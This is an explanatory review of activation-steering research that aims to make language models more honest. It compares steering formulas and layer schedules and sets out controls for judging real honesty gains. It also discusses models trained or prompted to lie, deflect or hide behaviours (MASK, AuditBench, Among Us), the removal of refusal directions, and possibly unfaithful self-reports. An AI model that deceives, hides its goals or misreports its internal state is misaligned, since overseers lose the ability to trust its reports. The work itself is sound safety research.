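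Fixed addition gives an already honest token an extreme value. Target projection treats a token just below the boundary like one far below it, while mirror projection makes only a small correction to the token just below the boundary.

The strengths that worked best on Llama were much larger than in this example: 4 for fixed addition, 36 for target projection and 4 for mirror projection. At strength 4, mirror projection moves a token from below the boundary to seven times its original distance above it. At strength 36, target projection uses a target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. This is less extreme than it sounds because the standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole answers, and single tokens vary more.

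The first column of results gives honesty ratings on the researchers' own scenarios, where the system prompt told the model to deflect. The other columns give the percentage of honest answers on MASK.

| Method | Own scenarios, Llama | MASK, Llama | MASK, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 63.2% |
| Fixed addition | 75 | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Target projection | 77 | 81.2% | 78.4% |
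| Mirror projection | 62 | 75.5% | 76.0% |

Llama scored 93 on the same scenarios when the prompt told it to be truthful, so steering recovered much, but not all, of the lost honesty. The MASK results are stronger evidence because the researchers used the settings they had already chosen on their own scenarios. Llama improved most on questions about known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and less on MASK's statistics questions. This may be because the training scenarios also state the relevant fact in the prompt and test whether the model admits it.

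The direction also worked on a model that Herbster and colleagues had made broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. This model scored 46.2% on MASK, compared with 56.3% for the original. A vector taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirror projection. In the game Among Us, steering only the two Impostors raised the Crewmates' win rate from about 49% to 95% with target projection and 80% with mirror projection.

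AuditBench is a set of models with hidden behaviours that an investigating agent has to uncover. The agent found about 42% to 44% of the behaviours without steering and 83% to 91% with steering along this direction. An older honesty-steering tool reached 35% to 39%. The new tool uses different training examples and a different steering formula, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

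Other researchers have had less success with steering. Herbster and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which prompting or fine-tuning worked better, and one of these found that steering elicited honesty only weakly. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to their own training examples and their search for the right layer.

### Spreading the change over several layers

The methods tested on MASK so far change one layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart, in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread a fixed total strength over many layers instead. At each layer ℓ they take the first principal component of the differences between honest and dishonest examples, and add it with strength

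α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the layer with the strongest steering and σ sets how widely the steering spreads. In a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, about 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and about 0.14 at layers 8 and 24. The strengths add up to about 10, which would be about 0.31 per layer if spread evenly.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the schedule raised the MASK honesty score from 20.8% to 38.0%. The table compares the schedule with steering at the best single layer on three other models.

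| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* compared single-layer steering with a depth-wise schedule on seven models. Single-layer steering made the two Qwen models less honest but worked better than the schedule on Mistral. The paper reports that the schedule beat single-layer steering on six models in its results section, but on five in its conclusion. Góral and colleagues tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter, which may inflate the gains for both methods.

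To check whether the shape of the schedule matters, they compared the Gaussian schedule on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with three others of equal total strength: random, even across all layers, and even across a band around the best single layer. The Gaussian schedule did best on both models. However, schedules with equal totals can disturb a model by different amounts. A principal component normally has length 1, so a strength of 0.31 disturbs the short activations of an early layer more than the long ones of a late layer. An even schedule may do worse because it pushes the early layers too hard. Testing a schedule scaled to the size of each layer's activations could show whether this is the reason.

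### Choosing the layer, tokens, vector and strength

Middle layers usually work best, but the exact layer differs between models. Herbster and colleagues chose layer 26 of 80 on Llama and layer 32 of 64 on Qwen, which is considerably deeper in relative terms. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7B version of Llama 2 and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. When they applied the layer-13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped sharply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then. Each new model therefore needs its own search, which can concentrate on the middle layers. If single-layer steering fails, as it did on the two Qwen models, a Gaussian schedule is worth trying.

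The choice of which tokens to steer made a large difference in the deflection scenarios. With target projection, Llama's honesty rating was 77 when Herbster and colleagues steered both the prompt and the response, but only 42 when they steered the response alone. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deflect before the model starts to answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from changing how the model processes the instruction, and it could be smaller when the model lies without being instructed to.

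A difference of means is a sensible default for the steering vector. It needs no training and did best in the comparison by Li and colleagues. For honesty, the direction from logistic regression was nearly the same on Llama (average cosine 0.94) but less similar on Qwen (0.80). Logistic regression also supplies the boundary that target and mirror projection need. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) object that averages miss differences in spread. For example, if honest projections are split evenly between 2 and −2 and dishonest ones between 1 and −1, both average zero and their difference gives no direction. They therefore apply a random nonlinear transformation to the activations, add the difference of means of the transformed activations, and convert the result back. They report better steering on several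 tasks, including truthfulness.

Fixed addition is the simplest formula and did about as well as the others on MASK, but its results changed sharply with small changes in layer or strength. Target projection gave the highest honesty scores on Llama and mirror projection the lowest, but mirror projection best preserved the model's other abilities. None of the three noticeably slowed generation.

Steering too strongly often causes noticeable problems in the text. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the writing worse. In conversations of several turns, Herbster and colleagues found that fixed addition made Llama reuse its earlier sentences more than the other two methods did. When they steered the model towards compassion instead of honesty, high strengths of fixed addition also lengthened its replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Another warning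 sign is text to which the unsteered model assigns a low probability. With fixed addition towards honesty, that probability fell at high strengths.

A model can also be steered too hard without becoming incoherent. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, their combined score rose and then fell, and the model answered more questions with "I have no comment". Such replies are fluent and contain nothing false, so a researcher who tracked only truth and coherence would keep increasing the strength.

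## Judging whether steering changed honesty

A steering vector may make a model tell fewer lies without changing anything that represents honesty. The model may instead become more cautious, drop the role it was playing, stop following the instruction to lie, or get better at recalling facts. The table lists controls for each of these explanations and a few others.

| What may explain the change | Control | Result that points to it |
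|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size | Add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and tokens | They change about as many answers |
| Damage to the model | Try both signs and several strengths, and rate coherence | Both signs move the score the same way, or it moves only once the text breaks down |
| Caution | Count evasions separately from true answers | Lies fall but true answers don't rise |
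| Refusal | Give the model harmless requests and unrelated tasks | It declines more of them |
| Persona | Ask the character about harmless details of its role | The model drops the role altogether |
| Ignoring instructions | Add an unrelated instruction, and test lies that nobody asked for | The model ignores that instruction too, or still tells the lies nobody asked for |
| General competence | Measure accuracy without pressure | Accuracy changes just as much there |
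| An effect that a prompt could have had | Add a request for honesty to the prompt | The request works as well as the vector |

Suppose a researcher puts a model under pressure to lie about 100 questions that it can answer, and tries three vectors.

| | Lies | True answers | Evasions | Follows an unrelated formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 | 30 | 10 | 95% |
| Vector A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 94% |
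| Vector B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 95% |
| Vector C | 30 | 60 | 10 | 50% |

All three vectors halved the number of lies. Vector B only turned lies into evasions. Vector C seems to have made the model ignore its instructions, so it might not prevent lies the model tells without being instructed to. Vector A is the most likely of the three to have changed honesty, though the researcher would still have to compare it with random vectors and check the model's accuracy without pressure.

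The problem with Vector C may affect the results of Herbster and colleagues. Their target projection worked much better when they also steered the prompt, which contained the instruction to deflect. Their tests on models with hidden behaviours are more reassuring on this point, because those models had learned to conceal through fine-tuning rather than from an instruction.

In the deflection scenarios, Llama was more honest under a truthful prompt than under any steering vector. But the truthful prompt replaced the instruction to deflect, so it measures how honest the model can be. To compare prompting and steering as remedies for deflection, a researcher would keep the instruction to deflect and add a sentence asking for honesty.

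Testing a steered model on unrelated tasks can reveal side effects that an honesty score misses. Target projection is meant to leave honest tokens alone, but it lowered Llama's scores on general ability tests. Herbster and colleagues found that tokens from ordinary requests fell near or below the boundary between honest and dishonest projections, so the method pushed them towards honesty as if they came from a lie. Although the direction separates honest reports from deflections, a low projection doesn't by itself indicate dishonesty.

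Even a vector that has a larger effect than random ones may not have the effect its designers intended. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an attempt to use features from a sparse autoencoder to make a model refuse questions about things it doesn't know and answer the rest. Steering with a single feature had no effect on how well refusals matched the model's knowledge. Removing 200 chosen features had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations away from that of removing 200 random ones, so the choice of features mattered. But removing the chosen features induced hallucinations instead of making refusals more accurate.

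### When both signs raise the error rate

If a direction controls honesty, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, at least at moderate strengths. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports an experiment where the effects weren't opposite.

Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe could distinguish the two copies' activations almost perfectly. Its AUROC reached 1.000 by the third layer in four of the models and 0.9997 at a much later layer in the fifth, Pythia-1.4B. Before fine-tuning, the best probes on activations for the same kinds of answers had AUROCs of only 0.725 to 0.838.

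Any fine-tuning would produce some of this separation. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 or more from the first layer. The direction that separated these copies had an average cosine of less than 0.05 with the honesty direction, but a low cosine is weak evidence that two directions are unrelated. The honesty direction also depended heavily on the wording of the questions, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions.

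Zolfaghari then added the direction to the activations of the copy fine-tuned on correct answers. In a pilot, the effects were negligible or inconsistent, and two of the seven runs showed none, possibly because the same vector is large in one model and small in another. The main experiment therefore set the vector's length as a multiple of the average activation at the chosen layer. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the models, with 60 questions per setting. Positive multiples push towards the copy trained on wrong answers.

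| Model | −2 | −1 | No steering | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

Llama's wrong answers rise from 53% to 80% when it is steered at +1, but they also rise to 78% at −1. Someone who tested only +1 might conclude that the vector causes dishonesty. Each figure has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so most of the other differences could be noise.

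The sample replies suggest that steering damaged the models. Unsteered replies were coherent, but many steered ones repeated a single word or short string dozens of times, most often in Llama. The scoring method compared each reply's embedding, a numerical summary of its meaning, with those of a correct and an incorrect answer, so it scored gibberish too. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction affects what the models write.

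The experiment is also only weak evidence that the direction has no effect. Even the smallest steering vector was as long as the activation it changed. Zolfaghari steered at the layer where the probe did best. This was one of the first three layers in every model except Pythia, but steering usually works best in the middle layers. The direction also distinguishes two copies of the model with different weights, and the copy trained on correct answers may never produce the state the direction is supposed to represent.

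### Why a good probe can be a poor steering vector

A probe may read a by-product of the model's judgement that later layers hardly use. If so, steering along the probe's direction may do little to change the model's honesty.

Ying and colleagues compared the two uses on Llama-3.1-8B. They took directions that classify truth across many datasets, and others that work on one dataset only. For 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the model's preference for the correct one:

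diff = log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

Then they added each direction at layer 15 and measured how much the difference changed. Directions for single datasets raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the model had assigned the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one, the first change would raise that ratio to about 3.15 and the second would lower it to about 2.80.

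The changes were largest where the model already strongly preferred the correct answer. In the tenth of questions where this preference was strongest, the single-dataset directions added about 0.10 and the general direction subtracted about 0.11. Both kinds had little effect where the model preferred the wrong answer. The effective directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely but raised the wrong one more.

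Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction is a mixture of narrower ones. If so, perhaps only the narrower ones affect the output. The test consists of factual questions, but the general direction also reflects sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy direction alone lowered the score even more than steering along the general one. Suppose a push along a factual direction adds 0.05 to the score and an equally long push along a perpendicular sycophancy direction subtracts 0.15. If the effects add up, a push of the same length halfway between them changes the score by (0.05 − 0.15)/√2, or about −0.07, even though the mixed direction could still be an excellent probe.

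These results show that a direction can be accurate across topics without steering well, so a developer may need one direction for monitoring and another for steering. The model may still use a general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues tested one model at one layer, with one steering strength and one sign. They don't report the effect of a random direction of the same length, so any disturbance of that size might cause the slight harm seen with the general direction. The questions also measure factual recall, and a model that lies to please a user might respond differently.

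The positive result is also limited, because the narrower directions mostly increased the model's confidence in answers it already favoured and, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, did not reliably correct wrong ones. Successful steering also wouldn't show that the model normally uses a direction, since a large enough vector can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary activations never engage. Removing the direction from unsteered activations is a better test of normal use.

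### Individual inputs and simple baselines

An average can hide effects in opposite directions. If a vector makes the true answer 10 percentage points more likely on 60 questions and 10 points less likely on 40, the average improvement is 2 points. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs and, for some behaviours, was often the opposite of the one intended. In 2025 Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt for building vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effects had high variance and many were reversed. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired training activations pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before steering.

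Steering with features from sparse autoencoders has similar problems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on such features using Llama-3.1-8B and public autoencoders. It found that steering was fragile and that its effects depended on the layer, strength and context. Reports of steering should therefore include the share of inputs on which it shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way, and the results at neighbouring layers and strengths.

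Prompting is often a hard baseline to beat. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its replies, and prompting did better than steering through the model's activations. It also reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. In response, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and tests them on Gemma-2-9B with AxBench's ratings. Neither result settles how well honesty steering works, because honesty is harder to judge than the presence of a concept. A judge can tell whether a reply mentions coffee by reading it, but has to know what the model believes to tell whether the reply is honest.

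A more relevant study by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested honesty techniques on a suite of dishonest models. According to Herbster and colleagues, it found that steering elicited honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning did better. They report that steering reduced dishonesty on MASK by 15% in that study and by 60% in their own. In their unsteered Llama, 46.4% of answers weren't honest. A 15% reduction would lower that to 39.4%, while their best method lowered it to 18.8%. The 15% and 60% figures come from different experiments, so the difference could reflect the models as well as the methods. Testing both steering vectors on the same models, alongside an honesty prompt and fine-tuning, would separate these explanations.

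Fine-tuning needs the same controls as steering. A model trained on honest examples may learn to admit to anything it is asked about. Researchers can test for this by asking the model about hidden goals it doesn't have and counting false confessions.

### Deception features and claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama-3.3-70B on a question whose true answer nobody knows. They told the model to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input. After it replied, they asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly.

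In one experiment, researchers changed the strength of sparse autoencoder features while a model wrote. Some features had labels about deception, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty", and others had labels about role-play. In each trial, the researchers chose two to four of these features at random and either suppressed or amplified them together. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the features suppressed and 16% of 50 trials with them amplified.

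Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying role-play should have produced more of them. They write that the result, taken at face value, implies that the model may be role-playing its denials. They don't conclude that the model is conscious. Even if suppressing the features makes the model more honest, its reports would reflect what it represents as true, which could be wrong.

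They ran three sets of controls, and each narrows the possible explanations without leaving only one.

The researchers repeated the steering after a prompt about Roman history, after a prompt about consciousness as a concept, and with no opening prompt. The model never claimed to have experiences, whether the features were suppressed or amplified. This rules out a vector that makes the model say yes regardless of context. It also counts against the idea that the model's denials in general are role-play, because the model still denied having experiences when the role-play features were suppressed. A defender of that idea could answer that the model has experiences only during the self-referential task, so its other denials are true. Alternatively, the features may not track whether a denial is sincere.

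**Factual questions.** On TruthfulQA, the model answered 44% of questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. Suppression did better in 28 of 29 categories. Berg and colleagues think this suggests that the features may belong to a general honesty direction. But the text gives no score for the unsteered model. If that score is above 44%, both interventions made the model less truthful, and amplification just had the larger effect. Amplifying deception could also make the model tell falsehoods on purpose, even if suppressing it doesn't make the model more honest than usual.

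**Content that training discourages.** Developers train models to deny being conscious, so suppressing the features might weaken the effects of training in general. To check, Berg and colleagues steered the model on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, and rated the replies from 1 to 5 for the unwanted content. With the features suppressed, the average ratings were between 1.00 and 1.35, so there was no sign of a general weakening. But these averages are so close to the minimum that a slight weakening might not have shown. The test also doesn't rule out that suppression weakens only the habit of denying consciousness and leaves other refusals intact.

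Later work makes this narrower possibility more plausible, although it doesn't repeat the experiment. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which safety training made models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. The researchers showed this partly by removing the direction that safety training uses for refusal. If suppressing deception features had a similar effect, the model should also become more likely to call a river conscious. Berg and colleagues could test this with the same prompts and features.

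Šekrst favours another interpretation, which Berg and colleagues list among their own limitations. People have written a great deal about their inner lives, and a model may continue in that style without representing what it does as a performance. Its claims of experience would then not depend on role-play features, so suppressing those features would leave the claims unchanged. This interpretation explains how a claim of experience can be neither a lie nor role-play, but it doesn't by itself explain why amplifying the features produces denials.

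When the features were amplified, one reply called the model "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". One of the features has a label about concealing an artificial nature, so amplifying it may have brought machines and illusions into the text, much as amplifying a coffee feature brings in coffee. A denial of consciousness follows easily from that subject matter. When the features were suppressed, many replies were short phrases such as "Focus on the present state. Yes." These echo the opening prompt, so the model may just have been continuing the exercise.

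The most useful missing control is a set of unrelated features changed by the same amounts. Berg and colleagues do not report one, so their results don't show how large an effect any comparable disturbance would have under this prompt. A researcher could also use the same opening prompt and then ask questions with known answers, such as whether the model has a body or remembers yesterday's conversation with another user. If suppression made the model claim those things as well, a gain in honesty would be a poor explanation for its claims of consciousness.

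Prompting is again a relevant baseline. Šekrst asked a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, whether it was conscious, using each wording of the question 25 times.

| Request | Claims to be conscious | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 2 | 23 |
| One word, no hedging | 9 | 15 |
| Ignore your guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 |

So a change of wording can shift such claims substantially without any steering. Šekrst also counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training data. It appeared about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the example conversations used to turn the base model into an assistant, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a large general collection of text. From this and related evidence, Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence about a model's inner state than a trained claim. The model is far smaller than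 Llama-3.3-70B and had different training, so these figures don't explain Berg and colleagues' result. They do show why a model that switches from denial to assertion hasn't necessarily become more honest.

All these tests concern why the model's words changed. None of them would establish whether it has experiences.

### Models that report an injected vector

Some models may detect when a vector is steering their answers, although the discussion so far has assumed that they don't. Berg and colleagues cite work by Lindsey (2025) in which frontier models detected and reported concepts that a researcher had injected into their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies such reports in three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-235B and OLMo 3.1 32B, using vectors computed from common English words.

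A model that detects a steering vector might answer differently because something seems unusual, or because it infers that someone is testing it. Its answer to a question about its own state could also partly describe the injected vector. Random vectors of the same length are also a useful control here, since they disturb the model without carrying the intended meaning. But the model might report meaningful vectors more readily than random ones, so a researcher could also add vectors for unrelated words and ask the model whether it notices anything.

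Steering can also change how readily a model makes these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the refusal direction, or adding a vector trained for the purpose, increased the reports. It warns that the same methods could produce more convincing but unfaithful self-reports. A steered model that reports on its internal state more often may therefore be no more accurate about it. Researchers can check its accuracy by injecting a known vector in some trials and none in others, then counting both correct and false reports.
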